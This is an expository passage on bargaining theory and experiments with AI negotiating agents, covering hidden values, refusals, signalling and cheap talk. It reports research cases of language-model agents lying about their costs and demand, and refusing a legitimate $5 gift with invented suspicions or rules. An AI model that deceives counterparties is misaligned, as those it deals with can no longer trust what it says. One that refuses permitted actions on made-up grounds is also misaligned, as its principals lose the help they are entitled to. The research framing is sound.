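Having more traders can also help a marketplace discourage lying about values. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rule, proposed by McAfee in 1992, that cancels the least valuable trade and uses its prices for the others. Suppose three buyers value a dataset at 90, 70 and 50 credits, and three sellers have costs of 20, 30 and 45. The rule excludes the buyer at 50 and the seller at 45. The other two buyers pay 50 each, and the other two sellers receive 45 each. None of these four can get a better price by lying, because the excluded pair sets the prices. Cancelling the third trade loses 5 of the 115 credits of possible surplus, and the marketplace keeps another 10. The rule doesn't help a single buyer and seller, because it would cancel their only trade.

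### Language models with hidden values

The theorem applies to agents that play equilibrium strategies, which language models may not do. Unusually honest models could in principle obtain more than 84% of the possible gains from trade, and careless ones could obtain much less.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, in which neither side knew the other's limit. Even the strongest models missed some of the possible gains, as the theorem would lead us to expect. The best-performing model opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually, and it had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. The model that conceded most readily closed the fewest deals as a buyer. Aggressive bargaining was therefore not the cause of the lost deals. An agent that demands too much in a sealed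 offer ends the talks, but over several rounds it can correct an ambitious opening. Some models also made the opposite mistake and agreed to trade at a loss when no price could have suited both sides.

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments, described earlier, only the buyer has private information. The seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The best order equals average demand. Because some trade is worthwhile in both cases, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. Liang and Xu compared nine models with a Bayesian benchmark, an equilibrium in which the seller updates its estimate of demand after each of the buyer's moves.

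| | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus before delay costs | Surplus after delay costs | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

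Since the benchmark always reaches a deal, the gaps come from how the models bargained, not from a theoretical limit. Before delay costs, the models lost 4.6% of the surplus. Only about a quarter of that loss came from failed talks, while nearly two thirds came from poor terms in otherwise sound contracts and the rest from contracts that lost money for one side.

The terms are poor partly because model sellers take a shortcut, opening with 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80. An order of 60 units is wrong in both markets and would waste about $366 of surplus in each, out of roughly $2,161 in a strong market and $961 in a weak one. In the benchmark, a seller that opens instead proposes terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and learns from a refusal that demand is low.

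Buyers with high demand have a reason to pretend it is low, because a seller that expects weak demand will settle for less. Liang and Xu classified the models' written reasoning turn by turn and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8%, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3%. High-demand buyers also ordered 7.1% less than the best quantity. This looks like the strategic behaviour the theory predicts, but the imitation was least common when the buyer was impatient, which is when the theory predicts it should be most common.

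Most of the loss-making contracts came from the two oldest models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its contracts lost money) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), neither of which reasons before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also in the weakest tier but does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer had overestimated its revenue. A simple profit check by software would catch these errors whatever the other side was hiding.

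### Would honest disclosure solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is for agents to reveal their values. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) states that when both values are public, somebody can always set a price that makes trade happen exactly when it is worthwhile. A seller who values an item at 40 and a buyer who values it at 70 could trade at 55. If those values were reversed, the agents could stop negotiating immediately.

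In one failed negotiation from the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, while the seller asked for 45 and then 34, and falsely told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The seller used the last message to reject 26, although accepting would have earned it 3.6. Disclosure might have saved this trade, because the seller would have had little reason to keep bluffing if both agents had seen the cost and the value.

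However, disclosure doesn't remove the incentive that caused the problem. An agent that can gain by misstating its value to an intermediary can also gain by misstating it to the other agent. Signed spending limits, like those in the AP2 payment standard, are only a partial answer because they prove what a principal has authorised, not what the item is worth to it. A buyer who values the dataset at 70 could sign a limit of 50.

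Disclosing first is also risky. In some of Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, all participants saw rankings of the values and costs, but only one side saw the exact figures. In all four models tested, giving the figures only to buyers reduced the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to sellers increased it. An agent might therefore refuse to disclose first even if it prefers mutual disclosure to mutual secrecy.

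In their main experiments, Erdogan and colleagues avoided these difficulties by putting the true figures in the agents' prompts, so nobody could misstate them. They tested whether the agents then did better, using ten models, three kinds of game and three levels of information.

| Game | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over one item | Own value only | A worthwhile price exists | Both exact values |
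| Swapping resources | Own values only | The other side's order of preference | Both sides' exact values |
| Double auction | Own value only | Rankings of buyers' values and sellers' costs | Everyone's exact values |

#### Bargaining over one item

Full information mostly helped here. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% under coarse information to 93.3% under full information. With six, Grok 4.7's rose from 80% to 100%. Any deal over a given item creates the same surplus, so more deals mean more total gain. Full information also prevented some mistakes, as Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal at a loss in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information and 5 of 90 with coarse information, but never with full information.

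But the gains were often less equal. On the scaled Nash product described earlier, an equal split scores 1 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19. Grok 4.7's average score among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The overall score counts a failed negotiation as zero. At six messages, full information raised the overall score for seven models and lowered it for three.

The effect of full information also depended on the size of the surplus. When different models bargained over a surplus of 15 or less, full information raised every pairing's overall score, by 8 to 78 percentage points. That fits the sealed-offer theory, in which small surpluses are lost first. When the surplus was above 35, all three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower with full information.

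#### Swapping resources

In barter, an agent that tries to get a larger share can reduce the total gain. Suppose agent A has two spare units of X and agent B has two spare units of Y. A values each X at 30 and each Y at 70, while B values each X at 70 and each Y at 30. If they swap two X for two Y, each gains 80. If A instead offers one X for two Y and B accepts, A gains 110 and B gains only 10, so the total falls from 160 to 120.

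A needs exact figures to make this offer with confidence. If it knows only that B prefers X to Y, it can't tell whether B would give up two Y for one X. With full information, A can see that B would still gain slightly, so the offer might succeed.

Erdogan and colleagues call such a proposal an extractive counteroffer when it replaces a better offer from the other side. In the 30 markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make these counteroffers, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the possible total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. Over all 90 markets, total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum with coarse information to 90.8% with full information for GPT-6 Sol, and from 97.2% to 88.4% for GPT-5.1.

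Other models benefited from the exact figures. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. These models had missed good swaps when they had only the rankings, so they had more to gain from full information. Harder tasks also leave more room for improvement, because good swaps are hard to find with ten resources instead of two. In that setting, full information raised the total for nine of the ten models.

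The instructions may have encouraged some of the greedy bargaining. The researchers told agents in this game not to accept an offer just because it was profitable, and to prefer a better counteroffer if the other side was likely to accept it. An agent with less aggressive instructions might use the same information differently.

#### Double auctions

The largest losses came in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each participant submitted one price and could not revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. This is Chatterjee and Samuelson's game with more traders. The table shows what share of the possible gains some of the models obtained.

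| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with full information. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers of every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers of nine models bid further below their values, so many bids no longer reached the asking prices. The damage was greatest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, because there was more surplus to try to capture.

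A seller with a cost of 40 that expects the buyer's value to be 70 might ask for 60, while the buyer, who can see the seller's cost, might bid 50. Either price would benefit both agents, but they don't trade because the bid is below the ask. They could trade at any price from 40 to 70 if both named it, but they can't work out which price to name from the values alone. When values are hidden, an agent that asks for a lot risks losing the trade because it knows little about the other side's value. This risk seems to have kept the models' prices closer to their true values.

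Differences in the rules probably explain why full information helped agents agree in bargaining but not in auctions. A bargainer sees the other side's offer before accepting or rejecting it, whereas these bidders had to guess the other side's bid. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents also named prices simultaneously and traded at the midpoint, but they had up to six rounds to adjust and reached deals when both limits were known. The auction results are therefore a reason for caution about revealing values in one-shot markets, not about disclosure in general. They also come from 30 markets, with models set to low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not measure how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same market.

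#### Telling only a mediator

Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator and keep them from the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in 30 of the resource-swapping markets with four models. The mediator was another copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the total gain, and it proposed a single swap that both agents could accept or reject. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. With less than full information, direct negotiation did better than the mediator, because the agents could learn from each other's messages and the mediator could make only one proposal.

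But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to ask the agents for them, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to that arrangement. Unless the mediator can check the answers, an agent that expects an even split of the gains has an incentive to understate its value when buying and overstate its cost when selling.

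## What a refusal tells the other side

Suppose the buyer's agent offers 30 credits for a copy of the dataset and the seller's agent replies "no". This example is invented, because published refusals tend to come with explanations. In the failed negotiation described earlier, from the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, the seller added a false claim about its cost. A bare "no" is simpler to start with because the buyer can learn only from the refusal itself.

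### What the buyer learns from one word

In the simplest case, the seller refuses whenever its cost is above the offer and accepts otherwise. Before making an offer, the buyer treats every cost from 0 to 100 as equally likely. If the seller refuses an offer of 30, the buyer can rule out costs up to 30. The remaining costs are still equally likely, so the average rises from 50 to 65. The buyer values the dataset at 70, so no trade is worthwhile if the seller's cost is above 70. The chance that a worthwhile trade exists therefore falls from 70% to 57%.

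Information theory measures what a reply teaches in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and an unexpected reply carries more bits than an expected one. A reply that had probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. The buyer expected a refusal with probability 0.7, so the refusal carries about 0.51 bits. An acceptance, with probability 0.3, would have carried about 1.74 bits. Weighting each figure by its probability gives the average value of the reply:

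0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 0.88 bits.

The buyer would learn the most, one full bit, from an offer of 50, because the seller would be equally likely to accept or refuse. But the buyer wants a good deal. If it could make only one offer, 50 would earn it 10 credits on average, compared with 12 for an offer of 30 and 12.25 for the best offer, 35.

The buyer could learn much more by asking hypothetical questions, which commit neither side. It could ask "would you take 50?", then ask about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven honest answers would narrow the seller's cost to within one credit, so a seller's agent has a good reason not to answer hypothetical questions about price.

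### Refusals that have nothing to do with the price

An agent can also refuse an offer that is high enough. It may lack the authority to sell, distrust the buyer, or have misread 30 as 3. A safety policy may forbid it from releasing personal data. A seller may also lack the computing time to prepare the copy, just as a buyer may lack the money.

Suppose such causes make 30% of the sellers that should accept refuse instead. Out of 100 sellers, 70 refuse because their costs are above 30, and 9 of the other 30 refuse as well. Since 70 of the 79 refusals come from sellers with high costs, a refusal raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the seller's costs are above 30 from 70% to 89%. Without the mistaken refusals, the estimate would rise to 100%. An acceptance still proves that the seller's costs are not above 30, because no seller in this example accepts by mistake.

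The average information a reply gives about the seller's cost falls to about 0.48 bits. Refusals now have a probability of 0.79, so the reply as a whole carries 0.74 bits, but some of this is information about the other causes of refusal. For the 30% of sellers with low costs, the reply depends on a chance event with a probability of 0.3, which carries 0.88 bits. Subtracting 0.3 × 0.88, or 0.26, from 0.74 leaves 0.48.

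The buyer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What the buyer could try |
|---|---|
| Price too low | Raise the price and change nothing else |
| No authority | Ask who can approve a sale, and send that party the same offer |
| Distrust | Pay in advance, or through an intermediary that holds the money |
| Safety policy | Ask for a version without the restricted records |
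| Misread message | Send the same terms again in a different format |
| No budget | Offer to supply the missing resource, or ask for a smaller copy |

The buyer's best next offer depends on why the seller refused. Suppose the buyer has one offer left and the seller will accept any price that covers its cost. If the refusal could only have meant a high cost, the best offer is 50, halfway between 30 and the buyer's value of 70. If some refusals came from misread messages, and a second message will probably get through, the buyer should offer less because some of the remaining sellers have low costs. There are 9 of these low-cost sellers, and including them has the same effect as starting the range of possible costs at 21 instead of 30, which lowers the best offer to 45.5.

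A lasting cause has a different effect. If 30% of all sellers have no authority to sell, they will refuse at any price, so the buyer can set its price as if they did not exist. The best offer is again 50, but the chance that the seller accepts it is only 18%, compared with 29% if every seller had authority to sell. After two or three refusals at rising prices, a buyer should suspect that price is not the obstacle.

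#### The "free beer" experiment

A small experiment from 2026 shows how varied refusals can be. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven AI agents the details of a prepaid card with $5 on it and told each one that the money was a thank-you gift to spend on anything it liked. Seven agents refused. One began to deliberate but stalled, neither refusing nor buying anything. The other three chose to donate the money to charity, although in one case a person had to make the payment.

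The refusals gave quite different reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.6, running in a coding tool, replied that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases. It added that it should never act on card details, and that it suspected a study of social engineering, because it could see a draft of the researchers' paper in the folder.
- MiniMax 2.5 concluded that the card was stolen or fake and accused the researchers of fraud.
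- GPT-5.1 treated the message as a security leak and advised them to freeze the card.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that as an AI it could not accept gifts or make purchases.
- Claude in a Chrome extension cited a rule against entering card numbers, but offered to help choose a product and fill in the rest of the form.

People made these offers, so the experiment doesn't show how agents refuse each other. But interpreting refusals only in terms of price can fail badly here. A buyer that took every refusal as a sign of a high reservation value would conclude that seven agents wanted more than $5, although none of them asked for more. The Chrome agent's reply was the most useful because it identified the one step that someone else would have to do.

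The stated reasons also call for caution. Gemini's reply suggests that AI systems in general can't buy things, but a version of Claude had already bought stock and set prices for a small shop in Anthropic's office. Cesarano and colleagues conclude that whether an agent can spend money depends on who deploys it and what permissions it has. If so, a refusal that an agent attributes to being an AI would often be better labelled "no authority". The paper is deliberately comic and reports one result for each set-up, so the rate of seven in eleven means little. The variety of reasons is better evidence because it appears in the transcripts.

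A higher price can make a suspicious agent more likely to refuse. Cesarano and colleagues cite a study in which people turned down cookies from a robot when the offer came with an unexplained $2 bonus. If AI agents react the same way, a seller could refuse a raised offer because it looked too good, and the buyer would be wrong to infer that the seller's cost was above both offers.

### Refusing in order to get a better offer

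So far, every seller that refused had either a high cost or a reason unrelated to price. A seller may also refuse a profitable offer because it expects a better one. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer values the dataset at 70 and will make one final offer if the seller refuses 30. The seller's discount factor is 0.5.

Sellers with low costs have the most to lose by waiting, so they accept 30, while sellers above some cutoff cost k refuse. After a refusal, the buyer therefore believes that the cost is between k and 100. If its final offer is p, it gains 70 − p when the seller accepts, and the chance of acceptance is proportional to p − k. The product (70 − p)(p − k) is largest halfway between k and 70, so

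p = (70 + k)/2.

A seller whose cost is exactly k must be indifferent between accepting 30 now and waiting for p:

30 − k = 0.5 × (p − k).

Substituting for p turns the right-hand side into 17.5 − 0.25k. So 12.5 = 0.75k, which gives k = 16.7 and p = 43.3.

We can check this with two sellers offered 30 credits. A seller with a cost of 10 gains 20 by accepting. Waiting would gain it 33.3, which is worth only 16.7 now, so it accepts. A seller with a cost of 20 gains 10 by accepting, but waiting would gain it 23.3, which is worth 11.7 now, so it refuses even though the offer is profitable.

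The buyer can therefore rule out only costs up to 16.7, not costs up to 30. If the seller is more patient, the buyer learns even less from a refusal, as the table shows for the same first offer of 30.

| Seller's discount factor | Highest cost at which it accepts 30 | Final offer | Average information in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.25 | 24.3 | 47.1 | 0.80 bits |
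| 0.5 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 0.65 bits |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 | No seller accepts | 35 | 0 bits |

At a discount factor of 0.9, even a seller with no costs would rather wait for 35 than accept 30. All sellers therefore refuse 30, so the buyer learns nothing from the refusal and makes the final offer it would have made at the start. The final offer is lower when sellers are patient because the refusal rules out fewer low-cost sellers.

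The failed negotiation between two language models is a real case of a seller refusing profitable offers. A buyer that took each refusal at face value would have concluded that the seller's cost was above 26, when it was 22.4. The log doesn't show that the seller had calculated the benefit of waiting, and its last refusal was plainly a mistake, because no better offer could follow.

### How the buyer ends up competing with itself

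Being able to make a second offer also hurts the buyer. If it could commit to a single offer, it would offer 35 and gain 12.25 credits on average. With two offers and a discount factor of 0.5 on both sides, its best plan is to open at 38.5 and offer 49 if refused, which earns it only 11.0 on average. The sellers know that it will raise a refused offer, so it has to pay more in the first round to persuade any of them to accept.

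The problem is worse when the buyer can keep making offers indefinitely. Ronald Coase described the original version in 1972, in which a monopolist sells a durable good. Customers who expect the price to fall will wait, which forces the monopolist to cut its price sooner. Coase conjectured that if the monopolist could change its price quickly enough, it would lose its market power almost immediately. Gul and colleagues formalized the argument in 1986.

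The same logic applies in reverse to a buyer that makes all the offers and doesn't know the seller's cost. If both sides have a discount factor of d, the buyer in one equilibrium opens at 70/(1 + √(1 − d)). A seller accepts the opening offer if its cost is no higher than 70 minus that offer.

| Discount factor per round | Opening offer | Chance that the seller accepts it | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
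| 0.5 | 41.0 | 29% | 10.1 |
| 0.9 | 53.2 | 17% | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 63.6 | 6% | 2.2 |
| 0.99999 | 69.8 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The last row uses the ten-second rounds and 10% daily loss assumed earlier. The buyer opens at almost its full value and nearly every seller refuses, so the buyer learns almost nothing from a single refusal. But the talks are still short because the offers come so quickly. Half of the sellers with costs below 70 accept within about 200 offers, a little over half an hour, and the surplus hardly shrinks in that time. The outcome is nearly efficient, but the seller gets almost all of the gain. This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because here only the seller's cost is private.

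Real agents won't necessarily pay 69.8, because the solution assumes that a seller's willingness to accept depends only on the current offer and not on the history of the talks. When the buyer's value lies inside the range of possible costs, as it does here, equilibria without this property can leave the buyer with much more of the gain. The buyer can also avoid the problem if its principal limits it to one offer and the seller believes the limit, but a seller that doubts it will still wait.

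Liang and Xu summarise the general prediction that bargainers should agree quickly when delay reduces what they can gain. The language models they tested took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium benchmark, and the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the attainable surplus, depending on how patient the agents were. Since the strongest models seem to have used the extra rounds to find better contracts, a refusal from one of them may only be a request for another proposal.

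### Delay as evidence of a high cost

A seller can show that its cost is high by waiting, because a low-cost seller would lose more from the delay. Just saying that its cost is high doesn't show this, since a low-cost seller can make the same claim.

Suppose the seller's cost is either 10 or 45. The buyer offers 30 now but will pay 50 once it is convinced that the cost is 45. Each round of delay removes 10% of the remaining gain. A seller with a cost of 10 would gain 20 by accepting 30 immediately, or 40, before the loss from delay, by waiting for 50. After six rounds the 40 is worth 21.3, so this seller would still wait. After seven it is worth 19.1, so the seller would do better to accept 30 at the start. A seller with a cost of 45 would lose money at 30, and its gain of 5 at a price of 50 is still worth 2.4 after seven rounds. So only the high-cost seller is willing to hold out for seven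 rounds, and if the seller does, the buyer can believe that its cost is 45.

The high-cost seller loses more than half of its gain while it waits to prove its cost is high, and the buyer loses half of its own. This delay is one way hidden values destroy surplus even when the agents eventually trade.

For software, the number of refusals is a poor measure of this cost. If the dataset loses 10% of its value per day, the low-cost seller would hold out for more than six days to get 50. At ten seconds a round, that is over 56,000 refusals. A seller that refuses a hundred offers in a quarter of an hour has given up almost nothing, so the buyer has learned very little about the seller's cost.

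Delay also fails as a signal if its only cost is a fixed fee per message. The fees would have to total more than 20 credits to make waiting unprofitable for the seller with a cost of 10, but the seller with a cost of 45 has only 5 credits to gain and would give up long before that. When both types pay the same amount to wait, the type with more to gain can always wait longer, and here that is the low-cost type. Token charges therefore can't replace a loss that grows with the size of the gain.

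A long series of refusals may also reflect an instruction about patience in the prompt rather than the seller's cost. The models did respond to such instructions. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, the talks became longer, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### How well language models read the other side

These calculations all assume that the buyer updates its beliefs correctly. Tests between two language models can't easily show whether either model does this, because nobody knows exactly how its opponent decides.

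*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the opponent with a simulator whose rules the researchers knew but the tested agent didn't. In each negotiation, the simulator had a hidden reservation value, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The researchers tested 13 language model agents in the same 1,800 negotiations, asked them to report what they believed about the simulator, and compared the reports with the truth.

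The experiments also varied how much the agent could learn from the simulator's behaviour. In some negotiations the simulator's offers depended mainly on its hidden limits, and in others they depended more on the agent's latest move. Its language sometimes reflected its stance and sometimes revealed little about it. One version made noisy offers with weak verbal cues, and another used pressure and hard bargaining. This variation resembles the difference between a clean refusal and a noisy one, although the simulator mostly responded with prices and messages rather than a bare "no".

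The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed clearly in how accurate their beliefs were and how much surplus they obtained. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that an agent understood the other side's replies. An agent can close nearly every deal by conceding whenever the other side refuses, without working out why.

Zhang and colleagues designed further conditions to separate bad inference from bad use of good information. In one, the agent received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have calculated from the conversation. In another, it received the simulator's true figures. If the correct probabilities improve an agent's results, its own inference was part of the problem. If the agent still can't match the best strategy when given the true figures, it isn't making good use of what it knows.

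The test also included negotiations in which no price suited both sides, so the right response was to leave. An agent that treats every "no" as a reason to raise its offer will eventually agree to a bad deal. One weakness of the method is that it relies on the beliefs an agent reports, which may differ from what determines its next offer.

### When the agent gives no reason

A bare "no" also leaves out an explanation that the seller could have given, and under some conditions the buyer can learn a great deal from the omission. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately published the standard argument for this in 1981. Research on language models in persuasion games, such as *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), still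 cites both papers.

To apply the argument to the dataset, suppose that the seller has refused 30 and that its cost is somewhere between 30 and 70, with every figure equally likely. The two agents will trade at the midpoint between the buyer's value of 70 and the cost that the buyer believes the seller has. The argument needs six premises:

1. The seller knows its cost, and the buyer knows this.
2. The seller can prove its cost, for example with audited bills, and can't forge the proof.
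3. The proof costs nothing to give and reveals nothing else of value.
4. Whatever its cost, the seller benefits if the buyer believes the cost is higher.
5. The seller decides whether to give the proof after it has learned its cost.
6. The buyer understands all this and interprets silence accordingly.

If no seller explains its refusal, the buyer estimates the cost at 50, the average, and pays 60. A seller with a cost of 65 would do better to prove it, because the price would then be 67.5. Every seller with a cost above 50 has the same incentive, so they all provide proof. The silent sellers now have costs between 30 and 50, and the buyer lowers its estimate for them to 40. Sellers with costs above 40 then provide proof too, which lowers the estimate to 35, and so on. In the end, only a seller with a cost of 30 has no reason to provide proof. Economists call this process unravelling. The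 buyer should therefore assume that a silent seller has the lowest possible cost and pay it 50.

If all six premises hold, the refusal rules out costs below 30, but the lack of an explanation suggests that the cost isn't much higher than that. This is surprising, because one might expect a firm, unexplained refusal to indicate a high cost.

Several of the premises are doubtful for AI agents. An agent may not have access to its principal's cost, or a filter outside the model may have blocked the deal for a reason not shown to the model. The statement "my cost is 60" proves nothing, since a seller with a cost of 35 could write it too. Giving real proof may also harm the seller, because audited bills can reveal its suppliers and customers. And a language model on the buying side may not infer anything from silence.

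The argument fails most clearly when a seller has a fixed policy of never explaining a refusal. It then doesn't decide whether to give proof after learning its cost, so it stays silent whether that cost is 35 or 65. If all sellers follow this policy, silence is unrelated to cost, and the buyer's estimate should stay at 50.

Mixed populations are more realistic. Suppose some sellers can never prove their costs, the others can choose whether to, and the buyer can't tell the two groups apart. A seller that has the choice provides proof if its cost is above the buyer's estimate for silent sellers, and that estimate has to equal the average cost of all the sellers that stay silent. Solving for the estimate gives these results.

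| Share of sellers that never explain | Buyer's estimate of a silent seller's cost | Price for a silent seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 51.8 |
| 10% | 39.6 | 54.8 |
| 50% | 46.6 | 58.3 |
| 100% | 50 | 60 |

If only one seller in ten has such a policy, the buyer's estimate of a silent seller's cost moves almost halfway from 30 to 50. The policy therefore also protects some sellers that don't have it. One with a cost of 32 can stay silent, and the buyer will assume its cost is close to 40.

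A buyer may still learn something from a policy of silence if the principal adopted it for this sale, after it knew the cost. The policy was then a choice to withhold proof, so the unravelling argument applies to it. If a company set the same rule for all its agents before any particular sale, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the buyer can't infer anything from it about the cost of one dataset. The agent's record can help the buyer tell these cases apart, because silence is more suspicious from an agent that explained its last twenty refusals than from one that has never explained any.

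Unexplained refusals can also help the buyer decide whether price was the obstacle. In the earlier example with noise, 70 of the 79 refusals were due to high costs and 9 to other causes. Suppose sellers with high costs explain half of their refusals, and those with other reasons never explain theirs. Then 35 of the 44 silent refusals, or 80%, are due to high costs. If the sellers with other reasons always explain, as all seven did in the free beer experiment, then every silent refusal is about the price, and the buyer should consider raising its offer.

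## Counter-offers, stated reasons and lies

Suppose the seller answers the buyer's offer of 30 credits with "55" instead of "no". The buyer can accept that price, so a careful seller won't name one below its cost. If the buyer assumes that the seller refused 30 because its cost is higher, it can conclude that the cost is between 30 and 55. The buyer values the dataset at 70, so it can now be sure that a worthwhile trade is possible, whereas a bare refusal would have left the chance at 57%. The counter-offer also shows that the seller is willing to keep negotiating, which makes a lack of authority or a safety policy a less likely reason for the refusal.

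A seller's asking price sets an upper bound on its cost, but the bound can be loose. Asking for 90 rules out only costs above 90, so a seller that opens high reveals little. A refusal is weaker evidence for a lower bound, since a patient seller may refuse a profitable offer.

### Conceding what matters less

Changing the price only divides the surplus differently, but concessions on other terms can make both sides better off. Say the dataset covers ten regions, and the agents have agreed on a price of 39 credits but not on the number of regions or the length of access. The buyer values each region at 5 credits and each month of access at 2. Each region costs the seller 2 credits and each month costs 4.

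The buyer proposes six regions for six months, and the seller counters with six regions for three months. The buyer would lose 3 credits on those terms. But the seller changed only the length, which suggests that length is its main concern, so the buyer accepts three months and asks for three more regions in return.

| Deal, at a price of 39 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 regions, 6 months | 3 | 3 |
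| 6 regions, 3 months | −3 | 15 |
| 9 regions, 3 months | 12 | 9 |
| 10 regions, 1 month | 13 | 15 |

Each side has conceded on the term it values less, which has raised the total gain from 6 credits to 21. One more swap of the same kind, to ten regions for one month, would bring it to 28.

A seller with the opposite priorities would have no reason to make the same counter-offer. If each region cost it 4 credits and each month 2, it would lose 3 credits by accepting the buyer's reply of nine regions for three months. But a seller that does care about length may still exaggerate how much it cares, hoping to get more for each month it concedes.

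### What cheap talk can convey

The seller could also have written "length matters more to us than the number of regions". Economists call such a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it can still be informative, because misleading the listener may hurt the speaker too. They test whether a message is "self-signaling", meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. The statement about length passes this test, but "My cost is 60" fails because sellers with lower costs would make the same claim.

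Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a message will work. If the listener ignores everything, the speaker may as well send noise, and the listener is right to ignore noise. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to lie.

Many statements fall between these two cases, because the speaker has reason to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk is then informative only to the extent that the two sides' interests align. Suppose the seller knows how many of 100 files suit the buyer's model, and the buyer considers every number equally likely. The buyer wants to license exactly the suitable files. The seller earns money on each file but doesn't want to lose a customer, so it would like the buyer to license 10 more files than are suitable.

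The buyer can't trust an exact figure here. If it did, the seller would add 10, and if the buyer then subtracted 10, the seller would add 20. But a vague message can work. Suppose the seller says only "few" or "many", and the buyer licenses 15 files after "few" and 65 after "many". A seller with 20 suitable files would like to sell 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "few". The seller switches to "many" at 30 suitable files, where its ideal of 40 is halfway between 15 and 65. The buyer's choices also make sense, since 15 is the average of 0 to 30 and 65 is the average of 30 to 100.

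In this example, no equilibrium has more than two distinct messages. If the seller wanted only 2 extra files, an equilibrium could have up to five. If it wanted 25 or more, its messages would convey nothing.

#### Talk about price

Interests conflict most directly over price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved that talk can't help either side when there is one item, one sale and a seller that posts the final price. In one of their examples, the buyer's value is $100, $50 or $10, and without talk the seller would charge $50. The buyer proposes a code in which it sends message A if its value is $100 or $10, and message B if its value is $50. Both sides would gain on average if the buyer kept to the code. But a buyer with a value of $50 would gain nothing by sending B and $24 on average by sending A, because A sometimes leads to a price of $10. The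 seller can foresee this, so it ignores the message.

Talk becomes useful when there is something besides price to discuss. In another example, a dealer has one car, and the buyer doesn't know whether it is red or blue. Half of the possible buyers are thrifty and want only their favourite colour, while the others will pay more and care little about colour. If the buyer names its favourite before learning the car's colour, the dealer charges $40 instead of $46 when the colours match, because it can then also sell to a thrifty buyer. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

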